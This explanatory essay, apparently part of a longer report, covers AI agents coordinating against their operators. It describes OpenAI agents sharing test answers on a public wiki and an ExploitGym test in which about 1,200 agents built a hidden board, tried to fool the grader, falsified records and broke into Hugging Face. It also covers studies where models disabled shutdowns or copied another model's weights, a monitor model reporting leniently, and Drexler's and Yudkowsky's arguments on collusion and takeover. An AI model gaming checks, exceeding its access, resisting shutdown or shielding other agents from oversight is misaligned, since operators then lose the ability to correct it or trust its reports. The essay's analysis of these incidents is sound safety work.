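The companies involved had arranged the event. Erbai's Hangzhou-based maker said it had asked the showroom's owner for permission and programmed Erbai with basic instructions, such as telling other robots to go home. It claimed the rest of the conversation was spontaneous, but this can't be confirmed from the video. At most, the event showed that some robots would follow another robot's spoken commands. The internet had no obvious part in it.

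Moltbook is harder to judge. Matt Schlicht launched it in early 2026 as a social network where AI agents could post and reply while people watched. Within days, some agents appeared to be inventing a religion. Fortune (2026) quoted the programmer Simon Willison, who called the site the most interesting place on the internet, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who at first compared it to science fiction.

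But some of the apparent agents were probably people. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that humans appeared to be getting onto the site and posing as AI. Owners could also tell their agents what to write, so a post about overthrowing humanity might have been an owner's joke.

The agents on Moltbook don't seem to have influenced each other much either. More than 56% of the comments were formulaic, and conversations quickly lost coherence as threads grew longer. Fearful posts got joyful replies about a third of the time. People had also signed their agents up to take part, so even a good conversation there wouldn't have been unprompted coordination.

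### Shared answers on a German wiki

In *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki on 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers describe about 18,000 posts that AI agents made between May and July. Most were on DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 names, but one agent could use several, so the number of agents is uncertain.

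Each agent apparently had a timed research task, usually with five questions. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question. It then had a break of about 43 minutes, when it could search the web but didn't know the next question. It had only about a minute for each later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent could quickly look up a shared answer instead of doing a difficult search.

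The agents began by posting lists of useful links on 24 May. From 16 June they wrote to each other directly and made around 13,000 edits in a week. They asked for answers, pooled their results and stored parts of a large education dataset across several pages. When a moderator started deleting pages, one agent posted a warning and pointed others to a backup copy. The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

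It isn't clear how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using the wiki, so that later copies could find it from the start. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Another possibility is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If an agent picks site i with probability p_i, the chance that two agents independently pick the same site is

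p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If two agents each pick independently from 1,000 equally likely sites, the chance that they pick the same one is 0.1%. If each picks one particular site half the time, the chance is at least 25%. Many of Anthropic's game-building agents similarly chose the same names for their code. Once a few agents had left messages on the wiki, others could also have found it through a search.

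### What the wiki investigators saw and what they inferred

The four researchers could read what the agents had posted, and they had records of visits to the site. They couldn't see the agents' instructions or their private reasoning, so much of their account is what they call a best guess. The later edition of their report on collusion.wiki gives the evidence for each step:

| Inference | Evidence | Status |
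|---|---|---|
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | Many names included "OpenAI" or "OAI". About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. | OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written to several sites. |
| OpenAI was running them internally | The activity was large, lasted weeks and included actions that OpenAI's public products would probably block. | Very likely, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the tasks were for training or testing. |
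| OpenAI staff found the wiki in June | From 21 June, 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI visited it with human-like browsing patterns. Another 42 addresses behaved similarly. | OpenAI hasn't given a date. |
| OpenAI then stopped the agents | The posts stopped one day after the first of these visits. | Plausible, but the task could also have ended on schedule. |

OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, the day after the report. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), company officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the break-in at Hugging Face. The visits from OpenAI's addresses suggest that some employees knew more than two months before the public did.

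In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to examples of unintended behaviour it had already published, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. OpenAI promised to propose one. Reuters' sources also said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation, but the company denied that its legal team had discouraged one. Fortune (2026) reported that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union.

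OpenAI's explanation has some support, since the company had already reported signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. But an owner whose website has been taken over needs to know, whether or not the behaviour is new to researchers.

Within a week, researchers had found traces of the agents on at least 12 more websites, several of which Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, leaving links to help each other. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Some used other people's access keys to download crime figures from an FBI site, although the figures were public.

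Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding new sites on 10 September. Most of the additional finds seem to involve the same group of agents, so they show that the wiki activity was wider than it first appeared, not that there were a dozen independent cases.

### How agents in a hacking test found each other

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were probably a separate group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what they did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI and had access to the agents' messages and written reasoning, which the wiki investigators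 lacked.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a specified flaw in a target program to break in and retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in.

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, where some noticed signs of other agents. In both this incident and the wiki incident, agents got around restrictions on what they could access.

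On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message in the store asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The store was on OpenAI's own network, but the agents later used the internet to attack Hugging Face and to share some files.

One agent responded to the discovery with "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Rao, who writes essays on technology, points out that such language doesn't prove the agent felt excited. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" in accounts of the incident call for the same caution, because they describe what agents wrote in their reasoning and how they then behaved.

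OpenAI's agents had been using other unapproved message boards in training since May. On 6 July the company switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased the messages on an earlier board. The next test began on the evening of 7 July, and within 20 hours some of its agents were communicating again. The agent that started the main board a few hours later didn't know about this first attempt.

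### A coordinator nobody appointed

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without completing it. They still expected to fail, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get past this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI was using no such check, so the agents could have received perfect scores by submitting the flags they had.

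About ten hours after the main board opened, a newcomer introduced itself to the agent that had started the board. The two had the same task, but the newcomer had a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer took over as coordinator, a role nobody at OpenAI had given it.

The coordinator wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It assigned agents to three broad projects: replacing the target programs with easier ones, tampering with the records of the agents' work, and interfering with the grading itself. It sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed on parts of their work. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work traceable to the coordinator.

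The coordinator sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents gave out the rest, and many agents chose their own work. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) is therefore partly right to call this arrangement "a sprawling hierarchy" with a boss. Between 7 and 13 July, the board had about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas, 19,000 with questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 mainly about coordination. For most agents, it was probably more like a busy technical forum than a company.

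Useful conventions often spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent created one too, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. Other agents began using this second mailbox and making their own. Another agent found one of these mailboxes the next day and made its own, which eventually accumulated 124 entries.

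On 13 July an agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then started adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages by the end of that day. The system wasn't fully reliable, because one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

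### HOLD, VETO and the fights over shared files

Agents that depended on the same files developed a set of labels to avoid interfering with each other. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project. Agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action. No software enforced these labels, so they worked only when other agents respected them.

Wijk and colleagues describe one case in which a team of AI agents coordinated well. The team had agreed that only one agent, B, would write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Another agent, D, had a tested copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed not to make further changes itself.

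Other agents used the same rules in ways that made them almost meaningless. One proposed a risky action, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes, and went ahead when no one replied in time. Another found that somebody had changed its files despite a HOLD, concluded that the culprit was either reckless or malicious, and set out to reverse the change and post a VETO. In another case, an agent noted that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to keep respecting it.

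These conflicts resemble those that arose when Anthropic's agents overwrote each other's code, although no human had told the ExploitGym agents to work together. The ExploitGym agents' rules were good enough to support projects lasting several days, but didn't prevent duplicated work. A single agent in charge of the same files would have needed no rules.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might deliberately crash its target program to find out whether an easier version would replace it. If the original didn't come back, the agent couldn't complete its task. Other agents collected information about the grader that would reach the board only after they had submitted their answers and stopped running.

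The coordinator assigned some agents to recruit volunteers, especially among agents that had nearly used up their budgets. When one agent that had agreed to an experiment tried to postpone it by two hours, a recruiter told it that its score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The agent appears to have gone through with the experiment.

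A simple calculation shows why the agents might have considered this worthwhile. Suppose a volunteer has a 2% chance of passing and an experiment would reduce that to zero, but would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected number of passes rises by

300 × 0.01 − 0.02 = 2.98

An agent that cared only about its own task would still refuse. These numbers are invented, but the agent that reluctantly volunteered made a similar comparison in its reasoning.

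The sacrifices were often smaller than they look, because many volunteers had already seen their flag and wrongly thought the grader would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated until others pressed it, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first suggested gathering information from the grader was more confident of passing. When its turn came, it decided the risk was too great and removed its experiment minutes before submitting.

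Still, a few agents took on extra risk for information they could never use, and described this as altruistic. Some experiments went badly. In one, an agent agreed to try restarting its computing environment and promised to report back, but its records end soon after the attempt. The others waited about ten minutes, concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everybody not to try the restart again.

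### Why about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face

The attack began as a search for clues about the grader. Agents thought private datasets on Hugging Face might include records of earlier ExploitGym attempts. On 10 July, one agent found working login details and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. After another agent reproduced the method, hundreds of others abandoned their projects to join.

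More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part in the attack, and many specialised in one aspect of it. Two of the main organisers hadn't led the earlier work. The original coordinator also sent some assignments, but it seemed to lose interest when it found no link between Hugging Face and its target program.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

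| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or other shared resources | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the agent's target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment, so most didn't need to be told to take part. The first two reasons suggest that agents mainly expected the attack to help with their own tasks. High participation is less surprising given that agents with the same problem had the same reason to want the information. Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help "peers", but they did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

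Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another continued but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But objections rarely changed what agents did. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

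No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered reporting any of the misconduct.

### What the agents failed to achieve

The agents obtained private database records and code from Hugging Face, but apparently nothing that helped them fool the grader. They built easier versions of many target programs but were never seen to get one into place. They also found ways to falsify small parts of their records. About 7% of the transcripts contain such changes, all of which seemed to be small tests. By 13 July, they had found no way to remove what the records already contained.

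The agents' best result from studying the grader was the beginning of the command that started it. A volunteer agent obtained this with help from at least half a dozen others. The teamwork was clever, but the agents could already have passed, and it didn't help them get a passing score.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main organisers. Wijk and colleagues think something external shut them down, so it's impossible to say whether they would eventually have succeeded. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents that found the board after that date adopted the group's practice of signing messages.

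Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That seems likely for experiments that ended an agent's run, since a single agent can't learn from what happens after it stops. Nobody compared the group with a single agent for the rest. A single agent might also have submitted the flag on the first day if it had not read the paper.

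### How reliable is the investigation?

The message counts are fairly reliable. OpenAI supplied a copy of the main board, and Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of messages to estimate how much of the relevant activity their transcripts covered. They estimated a bit over 90%. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less.

The accounts of what the agents were trying to do are less certain. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They found no sign that it had lied, but couldn't rule that out. Its summaries may make the agents look more organised or better-intentioned than they were.

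The transcripts also came mainly from agents that had used the board, so the finding that more than 90% joined the attack doesn't apply to all the agents in the test. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, about the lowest number that "tens of thousands" could mean, those on the board made up only 6%. Nobody knows how many of the others would have joined the attack if they had found the board.

OpenAI and the investigators set the questions and dates together. OpenAI could remove private information, and it provided about $400,000 worth of computing. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. In METR's copy of the report, they also admit they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and say this worry affected some of their decisions about the text.

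No one told the agents to look for each other during the test, and their instructions ruled out the shortcuts they took. But training may have encouraged them to cooperate, and its role is the largest gap in the evidence. An OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could have made them treat messages on the board as legitimate requests. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

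### Copies with the same problem

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Most or all of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues don't say how many agents of each kind OpenAI started, so these shares don't show whether the research model was more inclined to join. The wiki agents also came from OpenAI, but outsiders can't tell which models they used.

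Unlike an old image classifier, all these agents could read and write ordinary language, write programs and plan their own work. This let them provide most of what two systems need to combine their abilities. They turned a shared software store or a public wiki into a communication channel, invented a message format and, in the ExploitGym case, acted as orchestrators, so they didn't need an agent protocol.

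Having a shared problem also seems to have helped agents coordinate. Moltbook was built for agents to talk to each other, but they had no common task there and mostly wrote formulaic comments. On the wiki, one agent's answer could be what another needed. In the ExploitGym test, a way to fool the grader would have helped hundreds of agents at once. The agents also differed in other ways, including their models and training, so these cases can't show how much a shared problem contributes by itself.

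Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, expects more capable agents to create their own communication systems increasingly often. The repeated appearance of new boards at OpenAI between May and July supports this prediction for agents like these. It is much weaker evidence about agents from rival companies, which wouldn't usually share a software store or a test. The incidents also don't show a translation program, a vision system and a robot deciding to work together, because the agents that divided the work were general-purpose and could have swapped jobs.

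## Would different AI systems work together against their operators?

Agents running on one company's models have already worked together against their operator's instructions, but they were all trying to get past the same grader. Most AI systems that share a network have no such common problem, so they have much less reason to cooperate against the people who run them.

### What ganging up requires

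Being able to coordinate isn't enough for systems to gang up on their operators. Four conditions have to hold:

1. Their goals overlap enough for one result to suit all of them.
2. Each can recognise likely partners and tell them apart from systems that would refuse.
3. Each has grounds for expecting the others to do their part.
4. The expected gain is larger than the risk that one of them reports the plan.

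The last condition can be written as a calculation. Suppose a system gains G if the plan succeeds, loses L if another system reports it, and would earn a reward R for reporting it first. If s is the chance that nobody reports the plan and it succeeds, joining is better than reporting when

sG − (1 − s)L > R, or s > (R + L)/(G + L)

Suppose, with invented values, that an AI system gains 10 if a secret plan against its operators succeeds, loses 5 if it fails, and gets no reward for reporting it. Joining is then worthwhile only if the plan's chance of success is above one third. If the plan always works when kept secret, and 20 partners each independently keep quiet 95% of the time, that chance is about 36% (0.95²⁰), so joining is just worthwhile. A reward of 4 for reporting the plan raises the threshold to 60%, and joining is no longer worthwhile. The reward would also make the other 20 more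 likely to report the plan, which lowers its chance of success below 36%.

But copies of one model may not choose independently. If all 20 partners always make the same choice, s is 95%, and that reward is far too small to stop the plan.

### Narrow systems, copies and rival models

Narrow systems usually fail the first condition. A translation program is trained to produce accurate translations, and controlling a factory arm would not make its translations more accurate. It also cannot represent the arm, the operator or a plan. The pricing programs did have overlapping goals, but their operators shared those goals.

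Copies of one model meet the conditions most easily, at least when they have the same task. Their identical training lets each predict the others fairly well. Wijk and colleagues describe OpenAI agents forming "exact task teams" with duplicates that had been given the same task. But copies don't always have the same goals, because much of what an agent tries to do comes from its instructions. Two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller, for example, have opposed tasks. Copies can also respond differently to the same opportunity to cheat. Among Google DeepMind's 100 agents, some exploited a faulty grader and others objected.

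Models from different developers are trained separately, have different owners, and rarely work on the same test. An agent card can show who owns an agent, but not whether the agent would join a plan against its operator or report it. But the models have learned from much of the same text and can all communicate in ordinary language. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the ability to set one up isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Agents from two companies using the same board to work against both companies would be much stronger evidence of collusion between different developers' models.

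### Drexler's case that operators can prevent collusion

In his 2019 report describing AI as a set of services, Drexler argued that operators can readily prevent collusion, even among superintelligent systems. He was responding to people who thought such systems would inevitably collude, making it pointless to use one to check another. He republished the argument in 2022 with a new afterword.

In his proposal for question-answering systems, several different systems suggest answers, and others with different training check those answers for errors and deception. Any one of these critics can expose a deceptive answer. Each system receives only the information it needs for its job. The operator uses a fixed version of each system for every question, so no system remembers earlier rounds in which it might have learned to cooperate with the others.

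Much of this is good engineering anyway, because varied suggestions tend to produce better answers, critics catch unintentional mistakes, and limited connections stop faults from spreading. The design also doesn't require the systems to be well-intentioned. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay restating the argument, Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy for "even the most self-interested superintelligent AI".

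Drexler lists six circumstances that make collusion easier or harder. OpenAI's July 2026 test had only one of those that make it harder:

| Circumstance | Collusion is harder with | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Many | About 1,200 agents on the main board |
| Effect of a defector | A plan that fails unless everyone joins | A few refusals made little difference |
| Similarity | Different histories and opposed objectives | Mostly one model, with a shared problem |
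| Communication | A few restricted channels | A board that any agent using the software store could find |
| Repetition | A single decision, hidden from the others | Several days of visible activity |
| Shared knowledge | Systems that don't know each other's situation | Agents reading the same messages |

The incident doesn't refute Drexler, because OpenAI wasn't using his design. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and the agents found a channel it had overlooked. Drexler's argument depends on the restrictions working in practice. It also depends on reports reaching someone who acts on them, but the DeepMind agents that complained about cheating used a channel nobody was monitoring.

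Having many agents protects the operator only if a plan needs nearly all of them to cooperate. One critic of the argument pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because a large circle gives a rebel more people to recruit. Drexler replied that defectors still make large conspiracies difficult. Both can be right, depending on what the plan requires. If a plan needs only three participants and each agent has an independent 5% chance of being willing to join, the chance of finding at least three willing agents is about 8% among 20 agents but 88% among 100. If the plan also fails as soon as one unwilling agent reports it, the larger group is much safer for the operator.

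Copies of the same system are another difficulty, because they may have no reason to betray each other. Drexler accepts that operators should sometimes treat many copies as a single source of information. He would still limit what new information the copies can exchange, and deny them a shared clock to keep them from synchronizing their actions. An auditor could also restart a saved copy many times under different conditions. A system that couldn't tell a real opportunity from one of these trials would risk being caught every time it deceived the auditor.

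Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so describing a different arrangement that wouldn't resist it does not refute him. This is a fair reply to anyone who says collusion is inevitable, but it is less useful to a company that needs to know whether its own arrangement is safe. Running thousands of copies of the best model is also simpler than building a varied collection of systems, so companies may not choose the safer design.

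### Would very intelligent systems act as one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless someone first solves very difficult technical problems, takes the opposite view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he claims that sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even if people tried to play them off against each other.

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in a reply to Drexler. Suppose 20 systems are much more intelligent than the people in charge, and all 20 would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it would be hubris to believe that people could design incentives to stop them from cooperating, because the systems might find a strategy that people hadn't considered. Each system could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those likely enough to cooperate in return. People would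 be left out because they can't predict such systems well enough to make a reliable bargain with them.

The systems wouldn't need similar goals to work together. Suppose each of two systems assigns a value of 1 to controlling the future and 0 to either losing to the other or being switched off. If they disable the off switch together and then flip a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, which is better than being switched off. The deal stops being worthwhile only if their goals are exact opposites. If each values the other's victory at −1, the coin flip is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, the same as being switched off. Yudkowsky thinks that deliberately giving systems exactly opposite goals would take far more control over AI goals than current training methods provide.

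Another participant in the discussion objected that people are possible allies too. Two systems that both want to remake the world are rivals, so one might side with people against the other. Among 20 systems, some might also be at least partly on people's side and could form a coalition with each other. Yudkowsky's answer depends on his premise that the systems can make dependable agreements among themselves but not with people.

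That premise is hard to test because it concerns systems far more capable than today's. The July agents cooperated without reliable knowledge of each other, which suggests that today's agents may need less assurance than the theory requires. Their cooperation doesn't show that they could keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit them more.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the systems have goals beyond their assigned tasks. Drexler pointed out that a language model trained to predict text can describe an agent with goals without having those goals itself. This was more reassuring in 2022 than it is now, because companies also train models to complete long tasks as agents. But a persistent agent still need not have goals for anything after its task ends, and a program that only labels photographs fits Yudkowsky's description even less well.

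Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about which systems matter. Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak AGI systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but doubts they could do enough to protect the world from stronger systems built soon afterwards. Drexler thinks systems limited to bounded tasks could still be excellent at engineering design and at testing defences, and could help people prepare before more dangerous systems arrive. If Drexler is right, operators could get most of what they need without relying on the stronger systems Yudkowsky has in mind.

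### Do models protect each other?

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, tested how existing models treat one another. They placed seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies in a fictional AI company. Each model had a job that would lead to another agent being shut down if the model followed the rules. The model learned this from documents it read while working, and nobody asked it to protect the other agent.

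In one task, the model had to grade a set of financial results that clearly deserved the lowest grade, which would trigger the shutdown. In another, it had to mark 20 of the other agent's answers and had access to a settings file that could turn the shutdown off. In a third, it was moving files from a server that was about to close. Its instructions covered only files updated in 2025 or later, and the file containing the other agent's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) dated from 2024.

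All seven models protected the other agent at least some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when the records described a good working relationship. Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, and in one example it changed the file's date so the file would qualify. The models also protected agents that had been uncooperative, though much less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. An operator can overrule an open refusal, so it is much less dangerous than a falsified grade.

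The researchers call this behaviour "peer-preservation". Some critics think the name is misleading. In Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai says he would expect protective behaviour from models trained on human data, because people are usually protective. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute prefers to say that "models are just doing weird things" that researchers should try to understand better. Yujin Potter, who co-wrote the study, replied that the name describes the outcome, not the models' motives.

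A more serious objection is that the models may have recognised the company as fictional and behaved as they would in a story. Song's team also ran the file-moving tasks in two software tools that businesses use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the weights. The software in these tests was more realistic, but the situation was still invented. The wording of the instructions seems a less likely explanation. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind traced much of the earlier evidence of models resisting their own shutdown to prompts that stressed the importance of the goal, but Song said her team's prompts contained no such language.

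Other researchers later repeated parts of the experiment with five of the models. The models again generally gave more protection to agents described as good partners, but some of the rates were very different. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again. The 99.7% figure is therefore best treated as a result for one version of the model in one situation.

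The same follow-up replaced the other agent with a human employee who would be fired after a bad evaluation. Across four models, it found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent and protecting a person. Fortune (2026) quotes Song's team as suggesting that the protective behavior reflects either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". If models are about as protective of people as of other AIs, solidarity looks like the weaker explanation.

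In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models in a separate experiment and found that the presence of another agent affected how they treated their own shutdown. GPT-4o resisted shutdown 1% of the time without information about a peer and 43% of the time with it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. Some models overrode the shutdown decision, some refused on ethical grounds, and some complied fully.

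None of these experiments required two AI systems to coordinate. In Song's study, the other agent appeared in files and records and never had to recognise a partner, keep a promise or do anything in return. The results mainly concern the risk that one model will report another. If a model is reluctant to get another shut down, operators can rely less on it as a critic, even if the two have never exchanged a message.

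Kahn doesn't say how the documents described the other agent's origin, so the rates can't show whether models are more protective of their own copies than of a rival company's models. Tests of models from several developers show that the behaviour is widespread, but not that those models would protect each other.

### Can one model be trusted to report another?

One example from outside a designed experiment is the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol had joined the attack, and it read transcripts of it during the investigation. In one transcript, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private software and gave the change a harmless-looking description. Wijk and colleagues say that Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

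The investigators then asked a second instance of Sol to review the case. It suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators found no evidence that either instance was deliberately protecting the attacker. Sol's habit of adopting the attacking agent's point of view could be enough to produce a lenient report.

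A reviewer from a different company might have been stricter, since it would be less likely to share Sol's particular habits. This is why Drexler proposes using varied critics. But if models protect other agents because of something they all learned from human writing, using another company's model wouldn't be enough. Operators would have to test each reviewer, for instance by mixing transcripts of known misconduct with innocent ones and counting how many of each it reports.

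### A warning, or a shared shortcut?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the Hugging Face attack a major warning and possibly the last clear one. In a personal essay published that August, she wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier. In those earlier cases, a single agent typically edited a test or looked up an answer. In the attack, more than 1,000 agents worked on long projects, some of which continued after the agents that started them had stopped running.

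Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers. The scale of the cooperation surprised her, as did the agents that put their own tasks at risk to help the rest. She now thinks AI systems will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" by about the end of February 2027, meaning copies that run inside an AI company without its knowledge. These copies could interfere with the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as the company built them. If the company then handed more of its work to AI systems, the group might gradually gain control of the company. Cotra added an explanation after some readers thought she was predicting a takeover within six months.

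A less alarming reading is that hundreds of agents had the same problem and found the same shortcut. Nearly all the agents whose reasoning the investigators sampled had joined the attack to get information about the grader. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents wrote about altering their transcripts, they always said they aimed to fool the automated grader, never a human investigator. On this view, the agents cooperated to pass a test and had no wider aim against OpenAI. Agents with different tests might have ignored the board, as many of the agents on Moltbook largely ignored each other.

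This reading explains most of the behaviour, but not all of it. Some agents took on extra risk for results that could help only others. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks, because they believed this would disqualify the newcomers. These warnings took little effort, but they did nothing for the agents that gave them. If training had taught the agents to collaborate, they could also do so in situations without a shared test.

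Cotra's comparison has its own weakness, since there is no agreed scale for judging whether an incident is halfway to a takeover. In a rogue deployment, agents would have to keep pursuing a goal after their tasks ended and hide from people while doing so. The July agents did little of either, though Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had tried to fool people. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

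Even if the agents cooperated only because they shared a shortcut, their behavior is still a concern. Hugging Face suffered a break-in regardless of their motives, and companies often give many agents the same task. A better test of Cotra's view would give agents from several developers unrelated tasks and a way to communicate, then let some of them discover that others were breaking the rules. If they helped each other hide the violations with nothing to gain, a shared shortcut could not explain their cooperation.
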